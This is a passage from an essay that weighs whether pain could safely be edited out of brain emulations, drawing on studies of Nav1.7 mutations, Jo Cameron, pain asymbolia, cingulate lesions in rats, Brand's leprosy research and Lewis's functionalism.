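Cox and colleagues reported that the children's other senses were intact, but they had not tested smell. Five years later, Weiss, Pyrski and colleagues showed in *Loss-of-function mutations in sodium channel Nav1.7 cause anosmia* (2011) that people without working Nav1.7 cannot smell anything. The neurons in the nose still fire, but without the channel their endings do not release the transmitter that passes the signal on. Mice without Nav1.7 in these neurons did not avoid smells that normally repel mice, and mothers among them did not retrieve pups that had strayed.

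Mice that lack the sodium channel Nav1.7 throughout the body die soon after birth. Ahn, Black and colleagues (2011), in *Nav1.7 is the predominant sodium channel in rodent olfactory sensory neurons*, note that these mice reportedly starve, which suggests that they cannot smell. The mutation that prevents pain therefore probably kills the mice by removing their sense of smell. Losing smell is less serious for people, but it removes another protection besides pain, since people use smell to detect smoke, gas and rotten food.

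People without working Nav1.7 channels lack both pain and smell because nociceptors and the sensory neurons for smell use the same channel. Disabling every Nav1.7 channel in an emulation would therefore remove both, while silencing only its nociceptors would leave its sense of smell intact.

Losing the Nav1.7 channel also changes the body's own painkillers. Minett, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Endogenous opioids contribute to insensitivity to pain in humans and mice*, deleted Nav1.7 from the sensory neurons of mice and found more than twice the normal amount of an enkephalin, a natural opioid, where those neurons end in the spinal cord. When they gave the mice naloxone, which blocks opioids, the animals' sensitivity to heat and pressure returned almost to normal. The same dose had no effect on ordinary mice.

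The researchers repeated the experiment on a woman born without Nav1.7. She detected no brief pulses of painful heat without naloxone and 80% of them with it. She also mentioned pain in a leg she had broken several times. Her leg may have been producing damage signals for years while her body's own opioids kept them from reaching her brain.

Other researchers explain the insensitivity differently. McDermott, Weir and colleagues (2019), in *Defining the Functional Role of NaV1.7 in Human Nociception*, took skin samples from patients and recorded from their nerves, and found no C-fibre nociceptors, the thin, slow fibres that carry much burning and aching pain. If those fibres are gone, naloxone cannot bring their signals back. *Painful and painless mutations of SCN9A and SCN11A voltage-gated sodium channels* mentions the further difficulty that rats without the channel did not show the change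 in opioids.

MacDonald and colleagues defended the opioid explanation with recordings from mice. In mice without Nav1.7, nociceptors responded to painful heat much as usual but released less transmitter in the spinal cord. Triggering any release took about three times the normal current, and naloxone removed almost all of the difference. Injecting naloxone around the spinal cord reversed 76% of the mice's insensitivity to heat. The team also gave naloxone to two men without the channel. One felt the heat much more strongly, but the other, the man with the tingling, still rated it at zero.

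Counting the woman in the earlier experiment, naloxone worked in two of three people. Missing fibres cannot explain why it worked in those two, and opioids alone do not explain why it failed in the third. Both mechanisms probably operate in people, in proportions that vary between patients, but three patients are too few to conclude more.

Drug companies developed compounds that block Nav1.7, hoping to give ordinary patients the same freedom from pain. The opioid result helps explain why these compounds turned out to be weak painkillers. Minett and colleagues suggest that natural opioids rise only when the channel loses almost all its function. *Analgesia linked to Nav1.7 loss of function requires µ- and δ-opioid receptors* likewise argues that a partial block cannot reproduce all the effects of deleting the gene.

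Blocking a channel in an emulation could fail in the same way, for a different reason. An editor can block every copy of the channel in software, but a model made of neurons and connections has no genes to raise its opioid levels in response. Its nociceptors would be in much the same state as those of a mutant mouse on naloxone, which feels most of what a normal mouse feels. Input removal would avoid the problem because it does not depend on a chemical response.

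Insensitivity may not be permanent either. The woman with the painless appendicitis has a sister with the same condition, who began to feel some pain in adolescence and reported being oversensitive to both pain and smells after a pregnancy. Nobody knows what changed. The sister's mutation disables the channel completely, so some other part of her nervous system must have compensated for its loss.

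Another mutation reduces pain by making a related channel, Nav1.9, too active. According to *Pathophysiology of Nociception and Rare Genetic Disorders with Increased Pain Threshold*, the overactive channel keeps nociceptors in a state in which they cannot generate pulses. People with this mutation feel less pain, but they sweat heavily, itch badly and heal slowly. Itching is unpleasant too, so reducing pain can still leave a person with other aversive sensations.

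### Jo Cameron

*Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov et al., 2019) describes a woman whom newspapers soon identified as Jo Cameron. At 66 she had a hand operation that patients usually find very painful afterwards, but she took only paracetamol. A year earlier, surgeons had replaced a badly degenerated hip that she said had never hurt. She had cut and burned herself all her life, and often noticed a burn only when she smelled her own flesh, a warning that people without Nav1.7 would miss because they cannot smell.

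She is also unusually calm. She got the lowest possible scores on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, not even in a recent road accident. She reported often forgetting words mid-sentence.

Cameron has a common variant of *FAAH*, the gene for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, and a small deletion in a neighbouring gene, *FAAH-OUT*. Anandamide is a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained about 70% more of it than that of four people used for comparison. Her son inherited the deletion without the variant and is partly insensitive to pain. Her mother and daughter, who lack the deletion, feel pain normally.

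In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023) made the same deletion in cultured human cells, which roughly halved the activity of *FAAH*. They also grew a layer of Cameron's skin cells and scratched a gap in it. Her cells closed the gap faster than other women's did, which fits her report that her wounds heal quickly and leave little or no scar. But her doctors found multiple scars on her arms and hands.

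Cameron's life is good evidence that a person can manage without ordinary pain and fear. She brought up two children and reached her late sixties fit and cheerful. But she would probably have seen a doctor about her hip sooner if it had hurt.

A single case also proves very little. In Cameron's skin cells, 1,145 genes were at least twice as active or less than half as active as in the comparison group, so researchers cannot attribute her temperament to anandamide alone, and some of it may have nothing to do with either mutation. Skin cells are also an uncertain guide to the brain. A drug that blocks the enzyme did not relieve pain in people with arthritis of the knee. Cameron became a case report because she was healthy enough at 66 to surprise an anaesthetist. Someone with the same mutations who had died at 30 of a painless infection would probably have gone unnoticed, and others may be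 living ordinary lives unaware that they are different. Habib and colleagues found a similar deletion in one Colombian man in a genetic database, but nobody had recorded whether he feels pain.

Cameron's case is also a poor model for input removal. The enzyme works in the brain as well as in the nerves, so blocking damage signals from the body would not give an emulation her calm.

### Judging other people's pain

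*Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006) tested how well patients with congenital insensitivity to pain recognise pain in others. The patients rated verbal descriptions of painful situations much as healthy volunteers did, and they were about as good at reading pain in a face. But when they watched video clips of painful events in which the victim did not visibly or audibly react, they gave lower and more variable ratings than the volunteers and were less upset.

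Patients who scored higher for emotional empathy judged other people's pain to be greater. The researchers found no such link in the healthy volunteers. A brain-imaging study three years later, which The Psychologist reported, suggests that some patients judge pain by taking the other person's point of view. The higher a patient scored for empathy, the more the clips activated regions near the middle of the brain that people use for this. Healthy volunteers seem to rely more on rehearsing the sensation itself.

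So the patients know what hurts, and they respond to distress when they can see or hear it. They are most likely to misjudge the pain of an injured person who is silent, such as someone stoical or unconscious. An emulation that grew up without pain and then worked as a nurse could make the same mistake. The experiment measured ratings of short clips, and is no evidence that people who feel no pain are unkind.

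### Born without pain, or edited later

A person born without pain has to learn about every danger without it, and much of the worst damage in these families happened to small children. An emulation that starts out as a newborn rat or a human infant would face the same difficulty, at least if injuries to its virtual body last. A copy of an adult would start with the caution the adult had already learned. It would also remember what pain is like, so it should have less trouble recognising an injury when the victim is silent.

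The adult is worse off in one respect, because it has had no practice at checking itself for injuries. People who have never felt pain spend years learning to look at their hands and feet, usually with parents who look too. Someone who loses pain at 40 has relied on it until then. Even with a lifetime's practice, Cameron burned herself without noticing.

Diabetes and leprosy can both destroy feeling in the feet of adults who have felt ordinary pain for decades. These people then walk on blisters and ulcers until the wounds become infected. Both diseases usually dull touch as well, and diabetes slows healing, so the damage is worse than losing pain alone would cause. Still, these cases show that knowing about injuries does not reliably prevent them once pain is gone.

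A brain that has grown up with damage signals may also react badly to losing them. Most people who lose a limb as adults later feel pain in the missing limb, whereas people born without a limb seldom do. The risk is probably smaller for an emulation, because amputation severs nerves and removes touch along with pain, while removing the emulation's pain input injures nothing. Still, a grown emulation may not end up as free of pain as someone born without Nav1.7, so anyone who makes this edit should ask the emulation afterwards whether anything has started to hurt.

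## Pain that is felt but does not bother

An emulation that could still feel where a burn was and how strong it was, but did not find it unpleasant, might be safer than someone born unable to feel pain. A few people with brain damage seem to have come close to this state, in a condition doctors call pain asymbolia. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases at about 30.

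### Anna H.

Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel, two doctors in Vienna, described the first case of pain asymbolia in 1928. *Die Schmerzasymbolie* (Jahn and Steinberg, 2020) retells it from the original papers. Anna H. was 73 and still working as a saleswoman when she had a stroke in August 1927, which impaired her speech and her ability to carry out movements. When the doctors pricked her with a needle, she stayed calm, drew back slightly or just rubbed the spot.

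They then hit and pinched her, poured cold water over her limbs, held a flame to her finger, blew a shrill whistle next to her ear and burned magnesium wire in front of her eyes. She clearly noticed all of this. The strongest stimuli made her arm or leg twitch, and her face changed much as it would in someone in pain, but her pupils and heart rate did not. She lifted her skirt to offer the doctors a place on her thigh that they had already pricked. When they asked whether she was in pain, she said yes, and once she exclaimed, "Ouch, that did me good!"

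Anna H. did not protect herself. She stayed friendly when the examiners threatened her with a knife and a hammer, and she injured herself with a needle and tweezers, apparently out of curiosity. Schilder thought the condition could also fairly be called "danger asymbolia", because his patients ignored threats in general.

She died three months after the stroke. The autopsy found damage to the left parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain, and to a neighbouring area needed for understanding speech. By 1930 Schilder had collected eleven cases, whose causes included strokes, tumours, syphilis and head injuries. The condition was often temporary. Griffith and Kind (2023), in *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain*, note that five of the ten patients in a 1931 summary recovered from it as their language recovered.

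### Six patients and an electric shock

Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda (1988), in *Asymbolia for pain*, used stricter criteria. They included only patients who were alert and cooperative, had no dementia or psychiatric history, could perceive pain normally, and reacted too little or not at all to painful stimuli anywhere on the body. Of the six patients who qualified, four had damage in the left hemisphere and two in the right, and the damage included the insula in all six. Berthier and colleagues suggested that the damage had cut the connections between the sensory cortex and the limbic system.

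The researchers tested the patients with heat, pinpricks, heavy pressure and overextended joints. The patients hardly flinched and did not complain, and some laughed. Three of them also received an electric shock of increasing strength and indicated when it became painful and when it became intolerable. On average they called it painful at 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people. The gap between the painful and intolerable currents was more than seven times as wide in the patients as in the healthy people.

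Berthier and colleagues found no significant difference in the first figure, and philosophers often cite this as evidence that the patients felt pain normally. But 5.1 is 31% higher than 3.9, and a comparison of three people with five could easily miss a real difference. The patients also found shocks above a certain level intolerable. It is hard to see why they would if the shocks were not unpleasant at all, unless a very strong sensation can be intolerable for some other reason. Griffith and Kind mention the philosopher Park, who thinks that the unpleasantness in asymbolia is greatly reduced rather than absent. If Park is right, the stroke did something closer to gain reduction than to deletion.

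*Pains that Don't Hurt* (Bain, 2014) reports that outside the laboratory, some of the six suffered serious injuries because they did not pull away. Five ignored verbal threats. The researchers, quoted in *Pain suffering and the self*, say the patients "seemed incapable of learning appropriate escape or protective behaviors". Bain thinks asymbolics are even worse at learning what to avoid than people who feel no pain at all. A patient Stengel described in 1940 recognised the horn of an approaching lorry but did not get out of the way, and the lorry nearly ran him over.

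These people had decades of experience with ordinary pain, and most could still tell when something was hurting them, but neither kept them safe. This is evidence against the idea that an edited adult could stay safe by relying on the caution it had already learned, unless the strokes had destroyed something besides the unpleasantness of pain.

It is also unclear which part of the damage mattered. Feinstein and colleagues point out that the lesions often extended beyond the insula and that nobody has replicated the finding. Their own patient, Roger, had lost most of his insula and still minded pain intensely. Timing may explain some of the difference, since Berthier and colleagues tested people soon after a stroke, whereas Roger had decades to adapt. The recoveries in Schilder's group suggest that the indifference can wear off, so an editor who copied one of these lesions into an emulation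 might get only a temporary effect.

### Whether the patients felt pain

Griffith and Kind doubt that asymbolics are in pain, and they have good reason to, given what the patients said. When asked whether a prick to her hand had hurt, one of Schilder and Stengel's patients said that it had, but that she didn't know what it really was and that perhaps her heart hurt. Two others remembered the doctors hurting them but said they had not felt it. In a 1948 report, two patients insisted that a pinprick did not hurt even when it drew blood. Many asymbolics also have trouble understanding speech, so their answers are hard to rely on. Griffith and Kind conclude that asymbolia is probably a symptom of several different conditions, and that philosophers should stop using it as an example of pain without unpleasantness.

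Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, accept that the cases are rare and ambiguous but think this conclusion goes too far. The insula lies close to the brain's language areas, so a single stroke can easily damage both. Some patients with asymbolia had no language disorder and did describe their experiences as pain. A person whose pain has changed may also be unsure what to call it. Duval and Klein suggest that doctors should not have diagnosed asymbolia in patients who never report any pain.

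That last suggestion makes sense as a rule for diagnosis, but it weakens the evidence. If only people who say they feel pain count as asymbolics, then asymbolics say they feel pain by definition. The remaining evidence is a small number of patients who spoke normally, said that something hurt and did not mind it. A single thoroughly documented case of this kind would show that the sensation can occur without the unpleasantness. The published cases make this likely but do not quite prove it.

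Griffith and Kind also object on logical grounds that if pain by its nature has both a sensory and an unpleasant part, and asymbolics have only the sensory part, then asymbolics do not feel pain. Duval and Klein reply that members of a kind need not share every typical feature, since a person on dialysis who has no kidneys is still human. For someone editing an emulation, whether the remaining sensation counts as pain matters much less than whether it is bad to have.

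### Surgery and morphine

Surgeons have produced a similar indifference on purpose. In a frontal lobotomy, they cut connections between the frontal lobes and the rest of the brain, usually to treat mental illness but sometimes chronic pain. According to Bain, patients said afterwards that they still felt the chronic pain but no longer minded it. Yet they still winced and pulled away from new pains, which Anna H. hardly did. Bain takes this to mean that the operation relieved their anxiety about the chronic pain without making the pain less unpleasant.

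An edit with only these effects would be very attractive, because it would relieve an old back pain that no longer signals an injury, and the emulation would still snatch its hand off a stove. But lobotomy also left many people passive, distractible and unable to plan, often for life. Passive patients rarely complain, so a surgeon who counted complaints could mistake apathy for relief.

Cingulotomy, a narrower operation than lobotomy, destroys a small part of the anterior cingulate on each side of the brain. Surgeons still occasionally use it for severe pain that nothing else relieves. Patients often say that the pain is still there but bothers them less. This relief lasts for years in some patients but only months in others. The operation damages personality far less than lobotomy did, but psychologists who tested patients afterwards found that some did less on their own initiative and had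 more trouble staying focused on a task. Pain is distressing partly because it keeps drawing attention, so weaker attention may account for some of the relief.

Most of the older surgical reports are inconclusive about what these operations did to pain. Surgeons often assessed their own patients, without a control group. Patients knew they had just had brain surgery for their pain, which could produce a strong placebo effect, and many were also taking opioids. Few reports included separate ratings for how strong the pain was and how much it bothered the patient. Patients whose pain came from advanced cancer often died before anyone could find out how long the relief would have lasted.

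Comparing an edited emulation with an unedited copy would avoid several of these problems, especially if neither knew whether it had been edited. Both could rate the strength and the unpleasantness of the same pain and take the same tests of attention and initiative.

Morphine can cause a similar state without surgery. Duval and Klein describe patients who say after a dose that their pain persists but no longer bothers them. Such remarks are reportedly common in emergency rooms. But the state is brief and ethically difficult to study, and the people describing it are heavily drugged. Morphine also weakens many pains and makes people drowsy, so a patient may ignore a pain because it has faded or because he is too drowsy to care about anything. A simulated opioid that acted only on the cingulate could help to distinguish these explanations, since it would not directly affect the circuits that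 keep the emulation awake.

Duval and Klein also see a resemblance to depersonalisation, a feeling of detachment from oneself. By some estimates, as many as 70% of people experience it at least once. If the same process underlies morphine's effect, depersonalisation and asymbolia, not minding pain is fairly common, but it may come with detachment from many other things.

### Rats that did not learn where they were hurt

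Experimenters can damage an animal's cingulate precisely and then test what the animal has learned, which they could not do with surgical patients. In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 2001, Joshua Johansen, Howard Fields and Barton Manning injected formalin, an irritant that hurts for much of an hour, into a rat's paw while the rat was in a particular place. Rats normally avoid that place afterwards. Rats with damage to the front of the anterior cingulate still reacted to the injection, for example by licking the paw, but did not learn to avoid the place as normal rats did.

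*Anterior cingulate cortex is crucial for contra- but not ipsi-lateral electro-acupuncture* reports results from a test of the same design. Rats given a sham operation, which left the cingulate intact, spent 305 seconds in the compartment before it was paired with formalin and 184 seconds afterwards. Rats with cingulate damage spent 316 seconds before and 365 afterwards, which was not a significant change.

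The result also holds in mice. *GABAergic cell transplants in the anterior cingulate cortex reduce neuropathic pain aversiveness* tested mice with cingulate lesions and also concluded that this area contributes to how bad pain is for the animal rather than to detecting it. In *Electroacupuncture inhibited carrageenan-induced pain aversion by activating GABAergic neurons in the ACC*, researchers inflamed the paws of mice with carrageenan. The paws became equally sensitive to pressure whether or not the cingulate was intact, but only the mice with an intact cingulate avoided the place where their paws had been inflamed.

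The two possible explanations for this have opposite implications for welfare. In the learning rule from the lever example, *V* is now the value of the place, the outcome *r* is −10 for the injection, and the learning rate *a* is 0.5. One injection lowers a normal rat's *V* from 0 to −5, and the rat stays away.

If the lesion removes the unpleasantness, *r* becomes 0 and *V* stays at 0. The rat goes back because nothing bad happened to it there. But if the lesion leaves the unpleasantness and stops the rat from connecting it with the place, *r* is still −10 and *a* is 0 for this kind of event. *V* also stays at 0, and the rat goes back even though it suffers there each time. The test cannot distinguish these cases because it uses learning to measure unpleasantness.

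Rats with cingulate damage can apparently still form a lasting aversion to electric shocks to the feet, according to *Roles of the anterior cingulate cortex and medial thalamus*. The damage therefore doesn't stop them from learning avoidance in general, which makes it more likely that it removed the unpleasantness of formalin. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the brain may learn differently from a brief shock than from long-lasting pain. In an older experiment that the same paper cites, numbing a bundle of fibres in the cingulate region reduced the pain of formalin but not the pain of shocks. An edit to this area might therefore relieve a long ache but not the sharp pain of touching a stove, though nobody has shown this in people.

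Tests that let an animal escape while it is still in pain would be more informative, because leaving a painful place requires less memory than avoiding it the next day. *The anterior cingulate cortex and pain processing* (Fuchs, Peng and colleagues, 2014) reviews experiments that measure escape as well as avoidance. An animal that no longer tries to escape a painful stimulus probably minds it less, if it can still move normally and is not simply passive.

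Even the more hopeful explanation, that the rats failed to learn because the injection no longer bothered them, is a problem for anyone who wants to remove suffering and keep its benefits. It implies that the unpleasantness taught normal rats to stay away. An editor could remove the feeling and keep the teaching signal only if different cells produced the two, or if the same cells sent them along different connections. Destroying the cingulate removed both, so we cannot tell from the lesion experiments whether they are separate in either way.

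### What the patients had lost

Philosophers disagree about why pain does not bother people with asymbolia, and each explanation suggests a different edit to an emulation. In *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* (2007), Nikola Grahek held that ordinary pain combines a sensation with a separate component that makes it unpleasant and moves us to act, and that people with asymbolia have lost the second component. Bain compares this to a security system that detects an intruder but does not sound the alarm.

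If an editor made only this change in an emulated cook, she would feel a burn in her palm and could say how strong it was, but she would not wince or learn from the feeling to avoid the stove. Everything unrelated to pain would stay the same, so she would still duck if someone swung a hammer at her and fetch a cloth if a colleague warned her that a pan was hot. She would be better off than a person without Nav1.7, because she could notice an injury she could not see.

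Unlike this cook, Anna H. ignored the hammer as well as the needle. Grahek could reply that her lesion had also stopped sights and sounds from affecting her emotionally. Bain answers that this does not explain why patients ignored spoken warnings, because someone who believes she is about to be injured has a reason to move even if her pain is never unpleasant. That is a good objection if the patients understood the warnings, but many asymbolics had trouble with speech, and Griffith and Kind suspect that the patients in the 1988 study did too.

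Colin Klein instead concluded from the ignored threats, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, that asymbolics have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity. He thinks of pain as a command from the body, such as "keep weight off that ankle". In his view, asymbolics still receive the command, but it has no authority over them, much as someone might hear a police officer shout "Stop!" and assume the officer means someone else.

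An editor who copied this loss would remove the cook's concern for her body but not her pain. She would ignore the burn, the hammer and the warning about the pan, and might hold her finger in a flame to see what happened. This matches the patients' behaviour much better than Grahek's account does. Whether the edit would relieve her suffering is less clear. Bain reads an early version of Klein's view as implying that asymbolics' pain is as unpleasant as anyone else's but does not motivate them to act. If so, the edit would remove the cook's protection without relieving her suffering. But that version does not explain why patients stayed cheerful and said that the stimuli did not bother them. In Klein's later work, as Griffith and Kind describe it, suffering consists of further negative feelings about the command, so it could disappear while the pain remained.

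Bain's own account combines the two. He thinks that a pain is unpleasant when it presents damage to one's body as bad, and that damage can strike a person as bad only if she cares about her body. He borrows an example in which two people watch a rock fall towards a vase, and only the one who cares about the vase is afraid for it. Asymbolics do not care about their bodies, so a burn feels to them like damage but not like something bad. Klein and Bain therefore agree that the stroke destroyed the patient's care for her body, but disagree about whether the pain that remained was unpleasant.

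If Bain is right, removing the cook's concern for her body would spare her the suffering of a burn and any fear for her own safety, but she could still be afraid for a child reaching for the stove. The case reports partly support this, since some asymbolics did have other negative emotions. One patient, however, drank when thirsty, which is surprising in someone who does not care about her body. Bain suggests that she no longer cared whether her body was damaged but still cared whether its needs were met. This is possible, but his only evidence for the distinction is the case it is meant to explain.

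The philosopher Frédérique de Vignemont uses several clinical examples to argue that pain and bodily care are not related in the way Klein and Bain suppose. In *Pain, care, and the body*, Klein (2017) replies that the examples are weak. Bain concedes that people who feel that a limb is not their own may be a harder case for him. If such a person did not care about the limb but still found pain in it unpleasant, bodily care could not be necessary for pain to be unpleasant.

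Bain's account fits the reports best, but they are weak evidence. He calls his conclusions tentative because the detailed cases are few and old and include exceptions, such as one of the six patients reported in 1988, who responded to visual threats. Strokes also rarely damage just one function, so Grahek could be right about pain even if every known patient had also lost some other function.

Klein and Duval (2023), in *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?*, trace this disagreement back to the nineteenth century. German-speaking neurologists looked for specific deficits after damage to particular parts of the brain, while French psychiatrists looked for symptoms that occur together. Schilder and Stengel worked in the German-speaking tradition. In the French tradition, Jules Cotard described a woman in 1880 who did not react to pinpricks, believed that she could not die a natural death,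 and tried several times to kill herself. If indifference to pain is usually part of a wider disturbance of this kind, someone editing an emulation will find it hard to produce the indifference alone.

But even on Bain's view, asymbolia does not show that an emulation without unpleasant pain would be reckless. He argues that pain is unpleasant only to someone who cares about their body, which leaves open whether an editor could remove the unpleasantness in some other way and keep the care. A cook edited like that would not mind a burn but would still want to protect her hand, so she would have a reason to cool it under the tap. No known person with asymbolia was clearly in her position. An editor could test whether the cook still cared about her body by swinging a virtual hammer towards her hand and stopping it short. If she doesn't move, the edit has probably removed more than the unpleasantness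 of pain, and she should not go back to cooking.

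## Whether a harmless warning could replace pain

The most attractive edit would put something harmless in pain's place that kept the emulation just as safe. The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Pain and Unintelligent Design*, imagines a perfect world where people perceive danger without pain, though he grants that pain deters more strongly and that evolution has tested it in millions of species. A simple argument suggests that no edit could achieve this:

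1. To protect a body, a signal has to take over attention, override other goals and teach avoidance.
2. Any state that does all this is pain, or is as bad as pain.
3. So an edit either leaves the emulation unprotected or leaves it suffering.

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives a reason to doubt that a harmless warning could replace pain. A brain plans using its own estimates of what is good for it, and those estimates can be wrong. Death would correct them too late, so pain provides an earlier correction based on the state of the body. Gwern imagines a mind for which running across burning sand feels good whenever it is the best way to reach water. If the sand is hotter than expected, or there is no water, nothing makes this mind stop. Gwern also thinks that the feeling of pain is an urge to act, so a signal without that urge would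 only be a kind of tickle.

He concedes that emulated brains might not need pain that hurts if long artificial evolution had given them perfect instincts. But a copy of a particular person lacks such instincts and makes the same mistakes as the original.

### Protection without pain

Some of the body's protection works without our noticing it. The surgeon Paul Brand spent decades treating people whose leprosy had destroyed the feeling in their hands and feet. *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (Brand and Yancey, 1993) describes how he studied walking at the leprosy hospital in Carville, Louisiana, using socks full of tiny wax capsules that broke under pressure and released a blue dye.

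A physical therapist with normal feeling in his feet ran eight miles around the hospital's corridors. At first he put the most pressure on his big toe and the inner side of his foot. After four miles his weight had moved to the outer side, and by the end his footfall had changed again. He made none of these changes deliberately. The pressure patterns on leprosy patients' socks were almost identical before and after much shorter runs, because the patients kept landing on the same patches of skin until the skin broke down.

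Brand inferred that damage signals had reached the runner's spinal cord and lower brain without reaching consciousness. He did not record from the nerves, but no other explanation is obvious for why the runner's stride changed and the patients' strides did not. An emulation could keep these signals, and they would probably cause it no suffering.

The body can also override a person's goals without a conscious decision. Brand was once looking up for a singing bird when his foot slipped over the edge of a path. As his ankle began to twist, his thigh muscle went slack and he fell flat, which protected the ligament. He felt embarrassed and irritated, and only worked out afterwards why he had fallen.

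The program that runs an emulation's virtual body could act as a similar guard, for example by stopping the cook's hand from closing around a hot pan. It would have to detect slow damage as well as sudden damage. According to Brand and Yancey, piercing skin normally takes more than 500 pounds per square inch, but one pound per square inch can kill skin if applied for hours without relief. The guard would therefore need to track the pressure on each part of the body over time.

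If a lever gives both food and a burn, removing the pain of the burn makes the lever attractive. A guard can also prevent this by blocking the press. The agent then gets neither food nor a burn, so pressing is worth no more than walking away. But the agent learns only that this lever does nothing, so it would have no reason to be careful in a body without the guard.

It is also hard to decide when the guard should give way. The cook may be willing to burn her hand to pull a child away from the stove, and a guard that stopped her would do far more harm than the burn. But if she can overrule the guard in an emergency, she can probably also overrule it for something minor, such as saving a sauce.

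Rules and inspections can prevent a good deal of harm without any new signal. At Carville, staff taught patients rules much like those for children born without pain, and used heat-sensitive images to find inflamed skin early. Surgeons there had performed 27 amputations in the six years before the campaign, and they performed none over the next few years. The change is impressive even without a comparison group, but other people in the hospital helped to watch for wounds. Although the patients kept their feet, they still got injured. Brand found scars or other signs of injury on at least 90% of the insensitive hands he examined.

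### Brand's artificial warnings

Brand's team also tried to build a substitute for pain. They made computerised gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and warned the wearer of danger with lights and sounds. Patients ignored the warnings because, in Gwern's summary of Brand's account, stopping was inconvenient and carrying on had an immediate benefit. The team then added electric shocks. The shocks stopped people, but some patients switched off the device, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again.

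This is good evidence that information alone is a poor replacement for pain. The patients knew what the signals meant and had seen what happened to people who injured themselves, but they still finished the job before responding to the signals.

But the patients' other motives were intact, and Brand could only add a signal to them. Suppose finishing a job is worth 5 to a patient today but will give him an ulcer worth −100 in 30 days, and his only warning is a light. Let *g* be his discount factor, the fraction of an outcome's value that remains when it is delayed by one day. If *g* is 0.9, the ulcer's harm counts today as 100 × 0.9³⁰, or about 4.2, which is less than the job is worth, so he carries on. If *g* is 0.99, it counts as about 74, and he puts the tool down.

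Pain works on impatient people because it makes damage unpleasant immediately. An editor could instead make the emulation more patient, or give this one warning more weight in its decisions. Raising *g* for everything would affect many other decisions, since the emulation would also accept more hardship now for distant rewards. Giving more weight to one warning is a smaller change, but no one knows where in a brain to make it.

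The shocks also don't show which feature of pain matters. They were unpleasant, but they failed once patients could switch them off. People can't switch off ordinary pain, so perhaps the patients needed a warning they couldn't turn off, whether or not it hurt. To find out, Brand would have had to compare the shocks with a harmless device the patient couldn't override, such as a glove that forced the fingers open.

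Another approach is to let people decide what to do when nothing urgent is going on. UCT News' *Dr Sudesh Sivarasu* describes a later glove whose fabric records temperature and pressure while the wearer cooks or cuts wood. The record shows where ulcers are likely to form, so the wearer can protect those places. The wearer must still care enough to act, but no longer has to stop halfway through a job.

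In *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI*, the Cornell psychologist Shimon Edelman (2022) thinks that a warning has to affect the whole system before it can hurt or compel action. His example is a video game that displays the player's remaining health. The player can ignore the display because it has little to do with her body. If the game were connected to her vital organs, losing points would become painful.

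Video game players rarely ignore a health bar that is nearly empty. They stop what they are doing and look for cover, even though most of them are enjoying themselves. The display works because they want to win and will lose within seconds if they do nothing. Brand's patients, by contrast, had an immediate reward in front of them, and the damage was days away.

Edelman also describes a theory by Kolodny and colleagues in which a warning is credible only if sending it requires committing a limited resource. Several parts of an agent compete to control its behaviour. To compete, each part has to commit some of a limited store of confidence, which it can recover if its action succeeds. The agent feels the loss of confidence as pain. If the parts could compete without committing anything, they could all exaggerate. This might explain why a brain can't rely on an alarm that requires no such commitment.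 In an emulation, however, a program could check the alarm against the recorded state of the virtual body. The theory also doesn't explain why losing confidence should feel like anything.

None of this evidence comes from an emulation, but it suggests that the first premise is too strong. Unconscious adjustments, a guard, rules and a more patient planner could each replace part of what pain does. They are weakest when an unfamiliar danger comes with an immediate reward, and the emulation might still need something that takes control of its behavior in those cases.

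### Whether the job is enough to make it pain

Suppose an engineer replaces an emulated cook's pain with a warning signal, W. When she touches a hot stove, W captures her attention, takes priority over her other goals and teaches her to stay away. A signal that does all this might simply be pain.

Functionalists seem committed to saying so, since W performs the same function as pain. David Lewis's 1980 paper "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" complicates this with two imagined cases. The first is a madman whose pain comes from moderate exercise on an empty stomach. The pain turns his mind to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to avoid it. The second is a Martian who has no neurons like ours. Pinching his skin inflates small cavities in his feet, and he groans and tries to make it stop, as a person would.

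Lewis wanted a theory on which both the madman and the Martian are in pain. He proposed that pain is whatever inner state typically plays the causal role of pain in the relevant population. The madman is in the state that typically plays this role in humans, although it doesn't in him, and the Martian is in the state that plays it in Martians.

The edited cook falls between these cases. W is pain if edited emulations form a population of their own, because W does pain's job in that population, but not if her population is humanity, where the state the engineer removed does that job. Lewis preferred a population that includes the individual, in which she is not exceptional, and that forms a natural kind such as a species. These preferences conflict for the cook. A company could apparently turn her W into pain by running a million copies of her, without changing anything inside her. That is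 very hard to believe, which makes Lewis's theory a poor guide to this edit.

His Martian is more helpful because he shows how much pain's role includes. The Martian's state distracts and distresses him, and he wants it to end. Protection may require much less. A chess player who sees that her queen is under attack drops her plan, saves the queen and avoids that opening next time. She might feel alarm, but a calm player can do all of this without it. The chess player also has no competing reason to lose her queen, unlike the cook, who has a reason to hold on to the pan.

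So the argument relies on two different descriptions of what the signal must do. A signal that interrupts the cook, takes priority and teaches her avoidance may be enough to protect her, but a state that does only this is not obviously bad to be in. If the state also distresses her and she wants it to end for its own sake, it is very probably as bad as pain. Defenders of the argument would have to show that a signal strong enough to move her hand must also distress her.

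Breathing offers some evidence that a harmless warning could not replace pain. The brain normally adjusts breathing without any conscious feeling. Edelman quotes the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, who observed that the state of the blood enters consciousness as an overpowering feeling only when the animal has to act, for example to clear its airway. The feeling of suffocation isn't exactly pain, but it is at least as bad, and it begins when automatic control is no longer enough. It may have evolved because nothing milder would work, or simply because it worked, since natural selection favours a less unpleasant signal only if it helps the animal to reproduce.

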